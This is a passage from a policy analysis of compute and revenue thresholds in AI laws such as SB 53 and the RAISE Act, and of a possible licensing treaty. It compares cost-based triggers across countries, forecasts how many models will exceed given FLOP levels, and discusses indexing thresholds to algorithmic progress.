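As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a similar test, with compute priced at average cloud rates "in the United States" (New York State Senate). According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. That version also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, if the smaller model's training compute cost more than $5 million.

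California then switched its dollar trigger from the cost of a training run to the developer's revenue. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

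New York adopted the same revenue test in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the change as narrowing the group with the heavier duties. The amended definitions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*.

| Law | Compute test | Money test | How the law prices compute |
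|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 operations | Run costs over $100 million | Average cloud prices at the start of training |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Above 10^26 operations, or distilled from such a model | Run costs over $100 million, or $5 million if distilled; developer has spent over $100 million in total | By compute cost, which the bill as introduced set at average US cloud prices |
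| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Company revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | It does not |

According to SB 53's findings, the revenue test is meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those whose revenue is also above the law's threshold must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

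Revenue is easy to look up but is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product to sell has only the lighter duties. A rich company also does not have to produce a release report for a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even if the model sets performance records. The 2026 amendment widened this gap in New York by dropping the clause on distilled models.

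New York's law resembles a licence in one respect. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The company renews this statement, which names its owners and contacts, every two years. This is a registration of companies, since nobody has to approve a particular training run.

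### The duty to review the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, so changing a number in them requires a new law. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figure by regulation.

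The department must consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules, and the views of industry, academics and others. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether it is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A treaty body could use these criteria almost unchanged.

Within California, revenue does well on all three practical criteria. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and if it is listed on a stock exchange, the figure is public, whereas its training compute may be secret. Between rival states, compute probably does better than revenue, because inspectors can count chips in a foreign data centre but have little reason to trust the accounts of a company that a foreign government controls.

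### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than SB 53 by using a trigger that does not depend on the model at all. Their sample statute covers any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper, which does not represent government policy.

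Their argument starts from the weakness of training compute as a proxy. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding although it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. It gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from computing for longer before it answered. It is also unclear how to count training compute. Repeated work might count twice if a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and if a model keeps learning after release, all the compute it uses in service might count as training.

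A rule that applies to models one at a time would not cover some dangers. A company might let a foreign spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models that together can do more than one large model. Or it might own a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two would be more dangerous together than apart.

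Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and depend on how well the whole firm manages its risks. Drug regulators can approve a product once because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI developers constantly alter their models, so a model-based law has to define when a changed model becomes a new one. A company-based law can instead require regular reports, and another before any decision likely to increase capability greatly.

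They expect critics to object that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that a company-based trigger misses dangerous models from smaller developers. If many of these developers had models that could help make biological weapons, they write, an entity-based law would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest.

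That gap matters more in a treaty than in a state transparency law. A licensing treaty has to cover a dangerous run whoever pays for it, and an efficient run may cost far less than $1 billion. The company approach is more convincing as a way to set licensed developers' obligations. A treaty could use a training run to decide who needs a licence, then apply conditions on security, staff and internal use to the whole organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar combination a sensible intermediate step.

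### One run at several prices

American legislators can treat $100 million as a definite quantity because they have one currency and a large market in rented chips, but a treaty would have neither. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The prices below are illustrative, except the H100 price of $31,250, which is MIRI's 2025 estimate.

On an American cloud at $3 an hour, the run costs about $208 million.

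If the developer owns the chips and keeps them busy for four years, each costs about $0.89 an hour. Each also draws about a kilowatt, which adds $0.08 an hour at a typical industrial price. The same run then costs

69.4 million × $0.97 ≈ $67 million

Now suppose a Chinese developer uses domestic chips that are half as fast and cost 100,000 yuan each. It needs 139 million chip-hours. Over four years each chip costs 2.85 yuan an hour, and subsidised electricity adds 0.20 yuan:

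138.9 million × 3.05 yuan ≈ 424 million yuan, or $61 million at 7 yuan to the dollar

| Basis | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud | 69 million | $3.00 | $208 million |
| American owner's chips and power | 69 million | $0.97 | $67 million |
| Chinese chips, subsidised power | 139 million | $0.44 | $61 million |
| The same, with the state paying half the price of the chips | 139 million | $0.23 | $32 million |

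The highest cost is more than six times the lowest, although every row describes the same amount of computation. Only the developer that rents would exceed a limit of $100 million. The figures leave out buildings, networks and staff. Including them would raise the costs in the last three rows, but those costs would still differ from one another.

Cheap electricity makes little difference. If the Chinese developer paid twice as much for power, its bill would rise by only about $4 million. The price of the chips matters far more. If each chip cost 200,000 yuan, the run in the third row would cost about $117 million and need a licence. An inspector who could not establish what a state-backed chipmaker really charged would therefore not know whether the run needed one.

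### What the accounts would hide

**Exchange rates.** The market rate of 7 yuan to the dollar suits goods that countries trade, such as chips. A purchasing-power rate, which compares what each currency buys at home, suits wages and land better. If that rate were 3.5, the 424 million yuan would become $121 million, and the run would need a licence after all. Even if countries agreed to use the market rate, it would change over time, so a developer near the limit could wait for the yuan to fall. A run costing 720 million yuan is worth $103 million at 7 yuan to the dollar and $96 million at 7.5.

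Governments can subsidise a developer with cheap loans, land, tax relief or free use of a public data centre. For every large model, inspectors would have to put a price on each subsidy to find the true cost, much as investigators do in trade disputes. They would have to do the same for American developers, since many American states give data centres tax breaks.

A company that owns both data centres and an AI laboratory can choose what one charges the other. At $3 an hour the run above costs $208 million, and at $1.20 it costs $83 million, though no money leaves the company in either case. Tax authorities usually deal with this problem by using the price that unrelated companies would have paid. That works for H100s in America, where many firms rent them out, but less well for a chip that only one company uses.

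A government laboratory may sell nothing, so a $500 million revenue test would class it as small. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies. This does little harm in New York, but the same definition in a treaty would exempt the developers that rival states fear most. Counting affiliates' revenue does not solve the problem. SB 53 treats organisations under common control as affiliates, so if a government counts as the controlling owner, every state-owned company in China has the revenue of the whole state sector. If a government does not count, a state laboratory that sells nothing still has no revenue.

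Whether a model exceeds a dollar threshold can depend on how its developer allocates shared research costs. Suppose a company spends $600 million on experiments that improve three models, then $80 million on each final run. If it divides the research cost equally, each model costs $280 million and all three exceed a $100 million limit. If it assigns the whole research cost to one model, only that model exceeds the limit. If it treats research as a general expense, none of them do. SB 1047 mostly avoided this choice by counting only the cost of the compute used to train a model, but this left out much of the research spending that made the model good.

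At 3% annual inflation, an indexed limit of $100 million would rise to $134 million in ten years. An unindexed limit, such as SB 53's $500 million, would lose about a quarter of its real value over the same period. A treaty would also have to specify which country's inflation rate to use, and no country's consumer prices track the price of AI chips.

### A treaty price list

Negotiators could try to remove these problems by ignoring what anyone actually paid. The treaty would list a price for an hour on each type of chip, and inspectors would multiply it by the hours used. Suppose the list sets $2 for an H100 and $1 for the Chinese chip, which is half as fast:

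American run: 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

Chinese run: 138.9 million × $1 ≈ $139 million

The two runs now cost the same, whatever the exchange rate, the subsidy or the owner. But they do so only because the list prices follow the speed of the chips. A limit of $100 million at $2 an hour is 50 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation is

50 million × 1.44 × 10^18 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The treaty could state that figure and leave out the dollars. If the list followed market prices instead, the old problems would return. With the Chinese chip at $0.60 an hour, its run would cost $83 million and fall below the threshold, so each government would press for low prices on its own industry's chips. Revising the list would also change the threshold, which would double to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP if the members halved every price.

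Using American cloud prices for everyone, as New York's first bill did, would have a similar effect, except that the threshold would move with the American market. If a chip shortage raised the price from $3 to $4 an hour, the compute equivalent of a $100 million limit would fall from 4.8 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and more Chinese developers would need licences because Americans were paying more for chips. China would be unlikely to agree to that, particularly while American export controls affect what China pays for chips.

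A price list would still let inspectors count chip-hours, which are easier to check than FLOP. A treaty could get the same advantage by setting its limit in H100-equivalent hours, and it could define a large developer the same way. A company that spends half of a $1 billion research budget on compute at $3 per chip-hour uses about 167 million chip-hours a year, the output of 19,000 H100s running continuously. A company trigger at that level would cover a state laboratory with no revenue, provided inspectors could find its chips.

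Governments could still use dollar figures for matters that rival states have less reason to dispute. Each could charge its larger companies higher licence fees, or let small companies file shorter reports, as California does. A small company would still need the same licence as a large one for the same training run.

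## Forecasts of how many models and developers would be covered

The threshold determines how many models a licensing body must handle and which developers and countries have a direct stake in the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, for example, American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP on site. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that hundreds of models had already passed that level, up from a handful in 2020. They confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and listed another 86 that might be. By May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number likely to be above 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more.

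### Two ways to forecast the count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the world's supply of computing power. They project the compute used for all AI work by averaging two growth rates. One is 3.4-fold a year, from a forecast based on chip production and data centre construction, and the other is 6.3-fold, the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They trust the lower figure more and give it three times the weight:

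0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1-fold a year

The forecast allocates 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other uses. The training compute is then divided among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in past years. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest run, and about 9% went to models in the next tenfold range. A simulation draws models at random from each size range until the compute runs out, and is repeated 1,000 times.

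The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest run. Kumar and Manning let it vary roughly between 5% and 50%. A 50% share leaves room for only one other run of the same size, while a 5% share leaves room for nineteen others.

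In a test on 2020 to 2023, every actual count also fell within the method's 90% interval. This gives the method only limited support, because the data used to fit it included those years.

Epoch AI instead starts by estimating the compute of the largest training run from the money invested in hardware, the FLOP each dollar buys and the length of the run. Then it projects how many notable models developers will publish each year and how many will come within a factor of ten of the largest run's compute. It estimates the sizes of the other models from the historical spread since 2010. Epoch AI varies three of these inputs to produce three scenarios.

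| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

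In the short run, the forecast depends most on how many developers keep up with the leader. By 2030 that hardly matters, because in the median scenario 10^26 FLOP will be an ordinary amount of training compute for a notable model. The forecast then depends most on the total number of models and how widely their training compute varies. Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs make little difference in any year.

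The aggressive scenario looks unlikely because it implies about 700 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, whereas Epoch AI expects around 100 gigawatts for all AI data centres that year.

The two median forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP are close for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30, but further apart for the end of 2027, at 47 and 80.

### What each forecast counts

Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if, for example, it set a performance record, cost over $1 million to train or has more than a million monthly users. Nearly every model close to the frontier meets one of these conditions, but many smaller ones do not. Epoch AI warns that, at thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number of models could be four times its projection. Kumar and Manning likewise regard their medians as closer to a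 minimum.

The forecasts count related models differently. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 more post-training. Kumar and Manning forecast released models and do not state a rule for these cases, though they exclude versions adapted by other companies. A treaty that required a new licence for each major round of post-training would lead to far more applications than either forecast suggests.

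Neither forecast includes models that developers do not release. A licensing body would have to review these too, since it grants licences before training, when nobody knows whether the developer will release the model. Kumar and Manning note that their figures may be too high for the EU, because its rules do not cover models offered only in places such as China. A treaty that included China would cover models offered there.

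### Known models at the end of 2026

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Its August 2026 data include at least three more: GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Threshold | Identified models | Developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | At least 36 | 13 | United States (7), China (4), France (1), Saudi Arabia (1) |
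| 10^26 FLOP | 2 or 3: Grok 3, Grok 4 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 | 1 or 2 | United States |
| 10^27 FLOP | None | None | None |

Taken at face value, these counts are well below the forecasts. The low end of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 is 51 models above 10^25 FLOP and 12 above 10^26. Even Epoch AI's conservative scenario has about 10 above 10^26.

Most of the leading models of 2026 have no public compute estimate. Epoch AI had projected 88 notable models for 2025, not counting post-trained versions, and 61 with known compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models that year, but *AI Sovereignty* (2026) has compute figures for only 37. So developers released about as many models as expected but published much less about them.

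The available estimates can be very rough. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 "speculative", which it defines as accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. In 2025 Epoch AI gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, but its 2026 data leave the figure blank.

Some outsiders think developers have already passed 10^27 FLOP. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* reaches the same figure for a three-month run on 200,000 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. That shows only what the companies could have done with their chips. Nesov's later guess for one of the largest Claude models, made after Anthropic's disclosure in December, was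 only 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Any developer that has passed 10^27 FLOP is probably one of five American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, covers about five to eight companies, but it wrongly states that no model had reached that threshold.

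Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that the forecasts for 10^26 FLOP were too high, and that the gap is not just due to missing data. If a leading developer trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that, two dozen models above that level by the end of the year seems unlikely. One reason may be that Kumar and Manning assigned too large a share of compute to training released models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments, not final training runs. If released models received 10% of all compute instead of 40%, the predicted counts would be reached about a year later, because compute grows about fourfold a year. The median forecast for the end of 2026 would then be about 7 models above 10^26 FLOP.

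The number of countries with covered models also depends on the definition. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, calculates from Epoch AI's data that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a broader sample of 164 "frontier" models from the same year, of which 79 were Chinese and 68 American. A low threshold would therefore cover about as many Chinese models as American ones, while at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP every identified model is American.

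### A threshold relative to the largest run

A threshold set relative to the largest known training run would keep the licensing body's workload steadier. Erben and colleagues suggested a tenth of that run's compute for the EU. The licensing body would recalculate the threshold every few months. If somebody trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

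Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models such a rule would cover each year from 2025 to 2028.

| Threshold as a share of the largest run | Median number of new models a year |
|---|---|
| About a third | 6–8 |
| A tenth | 14–16 |
| About a thirtieth | 20–24 |

The medians hardly change over the four years, but for a threshold of a tenth, the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35 models, so the body would still need spare staff.

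The stability also depends on model sizes staying as spread out below the largest as they were in the past. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030 ranges from 3 to 56. If the largest known run stays the same size while other developers catch up, more of them will come within a factor of ten of it each year, and the workload will grow.

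A single developer could also change a relative threshold for everyone. A run of 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^27 and exempt new models as large as any now known, even if that run produced a poor model. Kumar and Manning add that the choice between a relative and a fixed threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its distance to the frontier or from the absolute amount of compute used to train it. Distance to the frontier seems largely irrelevant to the risk that a model helps someone build biological weapons.

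### A body that can review 20 models a year

If a treaty body had enough staff to review 20 models a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would already have been too low in 2024, when developers announced roughly two models a month above it, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. For later years, subtracting each of Kumar and Manning's median totals from the next gives a rough number of new models.

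| Threshold | New models in 2027 | New models in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 48 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23 | 34 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 | 17 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 3 |

In 2027 the right threshold is a little above 10^26. Assuming that the count falls smoothly between 10^26 and 10^27 on a logarithmic scale,

log₁₀(threshold) = 26 + (log₁₀ 23 − log₁₀ 20) ÷ (log₁₀ 23 − log₁₀ 8) ≈ 26.13

threshold ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

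The same calculation for 2028 gives 5.8 × 10^26, about four times as much. Kumar and Manning's forecast stops there, but if the threshold has to keep rising with the supply of compute, at 4.1-fold a year, then in 2030 it is

5.8 × 10^26 × 4.1² ≈ 10^28 FLOP

Other projections are consistent with this. In Epoch AI's median scenario, more than 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030, with the first appearing around 2026. That averages at least 25 models a year, and the yearly number is rising, so a threshold of 10^27 would be too low. Nesov projects that the largest training runs will use 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, so a threshold of 10^28 would be about a tenth of the largest run in 2030.

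The body would thus need to raise its threshold about seventyfold in three years. It would have nothing to review in 2027 if it adopted 10^28 at the start, and too many applications by 2028 if it kept 1.4 × 10^26.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the forecast. Repeating the 2027 calculation with the low and high ends of Kumar and Manning's intervals gives thresholds from about 3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. The counts known so far suggest the lower part of that range, so a body that set its threshold in advance using the median forecast might have few models to review.

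### The danger of raising the threshold to save work

Raising a threshold so that staff can handle the number of covered models may exempt dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. The 2027 threshold in the example would cover neither model, and a threshold of 10^28 FLOP is twenty times the largest known training run. As training methods improve, any given threshold will exempt more capable models.

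The argument for a higher threshold is that a body with too many models to review will review all of them badly, including the most dangerous. Erben and colleagues relied partly on this argument in their advice to the EU. It is reasonable for a regulator that can still designate models below the threshold, but much weaker for a treaty body without that power.

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could instead lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff. In 2028, for example, the body could fully review 20 of the 48 new models expected above 10^25 FLOP and give the other 28 a short test for dangerous abilities, followed by a full review of any with worrying results. Developers could fund this through fees. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, so a 1% fee on a $30 million run would raise $300,000, probably enough to employ at least one expert for a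 year.

Reviewing several models from the same company together would also save work, because inspectors would not have to re-examine the company's security and testing methods for each model. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025.

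## Indexing the threshold to algorithmic progress

To keep covering the same capabilities, a treaty must lower its compute threshold as training methods improve. How quickly the threshold must fall depends on algorithmic progress, the decline over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett found estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so negotiators would have to choose among them before writing a rate into the treaty.

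### Estimating the rate

If a model trained this year with 10^24 FLOP does as well as one trained last year with 10^25, the compute needed for that level of performance has fallen tenfold. This comparison is hard to make in practice because developers often keep their compute secret, and models soon score near the maximum on the tests that researchers use to compare them.

Most treaty proposals rely on an estimate that is now dated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two tests of text prediction, separating the effect of scale from that of better methods. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2^(12 ÷ 8), or roughly threefold, a year. The study covered only pretraining. Its first version gave a range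 of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The version published at the NeurIPS conference widened that range to between 2 and 22 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average that Scher weighted towards some capability levels, using his own judgement, showed a fall of about 60-fold a year. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

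Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, has since raised his estimate too. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he reviewed the existing estimates and put the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

The newest figure is much lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier estimates in October and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wanted to know how much research work a given stock of chips could do, and so gave half the weight to the falling price of running open models at a fixed test score. The figure is therefore a poor guide to training compute.

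### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from technical choices. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, started from this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much models gain from extra compute, and b measures the quality of their methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so

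e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is fourfold a year using k from the Llama 2 family alone, and twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on whose models count. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. In this dataset, improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024. In the same dataset, the least compute with which any major developer could reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold over the study period, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A treaty body would use something like the 7.5-fold figure if it cared about the typical developer,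 and something like the 8,000-fold figure if it worried about the most efficient one.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues doubt that progress depends mainly on time. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales they could account for less than 100-fold. Some methods help far more in large runs. Replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. If so, developers became more efficient largely by building bigger models, and a treaty that capped the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP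 and the conclusion concerns runs of 10^23.

Negotiators would also have to choose whether to index the threshold to progress in reproducing existing capabilities or in reaching new ones. MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. That rate suits a treaty concerned with a known danger, such as the help that existing models might give to someone building a biological weapon. For capabilities that no model has yet, the relevant rate is probably lower, since Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute used.

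### A threshold that holds capability constant

If T0 is the threshold when the treaty starts and g is the yearly gain, the threshold after t years should be

T(t) = T0 ÷ g^t

The time it takes to fall a hundredfold is ln(100) ÷ ln(g). The table starts from T0 = 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain (g) | Threshold after one year | After two years | Time to fall a hundredfold | Error after a two-year delay |
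|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 9 times too high |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 2 years | 100 times too high |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years | 3,600 times too high |

Suppose the members argue for two years and leave the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If g is 3, a developer just below the threshold can now train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. That error is about as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds of 2023, and a treaty could probably survive it. If g is 10, the equivalent is 10^27 FLOP, twice the largest known run, and the threshold no longer works.

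At g = 60 the equivalent is 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, but the formula no longer makes sense at that size, because Scher's rate describes how developers catch up with existing models and nobody has built a model that large. The high estimates are a good reason to revise a threshold quickly, but not to expect that a small training run will soon outperform every existing model.

### Pulled up and pulled down

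The growing number of large models pushes the threshold in the other direction. On the forecasts discussed earlier, a body able to review 20 models a year would have to raise its threshold from 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027 to about 10^28 in 2030. To cover the same abilities at g = 3, it would have to lower the threshold over those three years to

1.4 × 10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

By 2030 the thresholds under the two policies would differ by a factor of about 1,900. Any compromise between them would work poorly, because it would overwhelm the reviewers and still miss dangerous models.

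A falling threshold would also come to cover training at sites too small for satellites to find reliably. The smallest site they can reliably find has roughly ten thousand H100s, which can perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would drop below that level after ten months at g = 3, five months at g = 10 and less than three months at g = 60. It would reach what a hundred H100s in a shipping container can perform in 90 days after five years at g = 3, 2.4 years at g = 10 and 1.3 years at g = 60.

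Barnett describes this path as ending when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If that card ran at 10^14 FLOP per second, it would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The same threshold would fall to that level in 9.4 years at g = 3 and in 4.5 years at g = 10. Better hardware shortens the time until one card is enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain in compute per dollar at 1.3-fold, so at g = 3 the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold a year.

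MIRI acknowledged this pull when it chose its own limits. It noted that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, and then decided not to give the point much weight. A treaty between rivals would have to give it more. One way is to add a floor to the formula:

T(t) = the larger of T0 ÷ g^t and F

F is the smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect. Once the threshold falls to F, it stays there, so the treaty no longer holds capability constant and its members must rely on other measures, such as informants or controls on chip sales. This is a loss, but without a floor the treaty would constrain mainly the states that chose to obey it. The review workload is easier to manage, because short tests can identify which models need a full review.

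### Four ways to move the line

A fixed schedule would write the reductions into the treaty itself, for example a threefold cut every January. Nobody could manipulate it afterwards, and developers could plan for it, though they could also rush to finish large runs each December. The bigger problem is that errors compound. If the schedule is based on threefold annual progress and the true rate is tenfold, the threshold will be 37 times too high after three years. If it is based on tenfold progress and the true rate is 2.5-fold, the threshold will be 64 times too low, and developers of harmless models will need licences.

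Negotiators could instead tie the formula to a published estimate and update g every year. Anyone could check the arithmetic, so disputes would be about the estimate. Epoch AI reports that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, found a bug in the 2024 paper's code that mattered little and a doubtful assumption that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Without that assumption, estimated progress might be as much as nine times slower. A treaty would need a rule for such corrections, since they could change who needs a licence.

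Sparse data can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times. Any statistician would discard the figure, but a state that wanted a lower threshold might object. States could also disagree about which test to use. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, while a hard one makes them seem to explain nearly all the improvement. Developers could influence the index as well, because they decide which compute figures to publish. A developer that wanted the threshold to fall slowly could disclose figures for only its least efficient models.

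With a reference model, the technical body would measure progress by experiment instead of statistics. Each year it would train a model to the same standard, using the best methods it knew, and lower the threshold in proportion to the compute saved. Hernandez and Brown did something similar in 2020. Epoch AI reports that they re-implemented 15 public models and found that matching AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, took 44 times less compute than it once had.

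The technical body would know only the methods that developers had published or chosen to share. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times more out of their compute than others, so a state could keep the threshold high by hiding its best techniques. The result would also depend on the skill of the body's own engineers. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, the more efficient models got 41 times more out of their compute than the less efficient ones. A small reference model would miss methods that help only at large scale, while a large one would be expensive and perhaps dangerous. The body would also have developed a very good method for training models cheaply, which it would have to keep secret from its own members.

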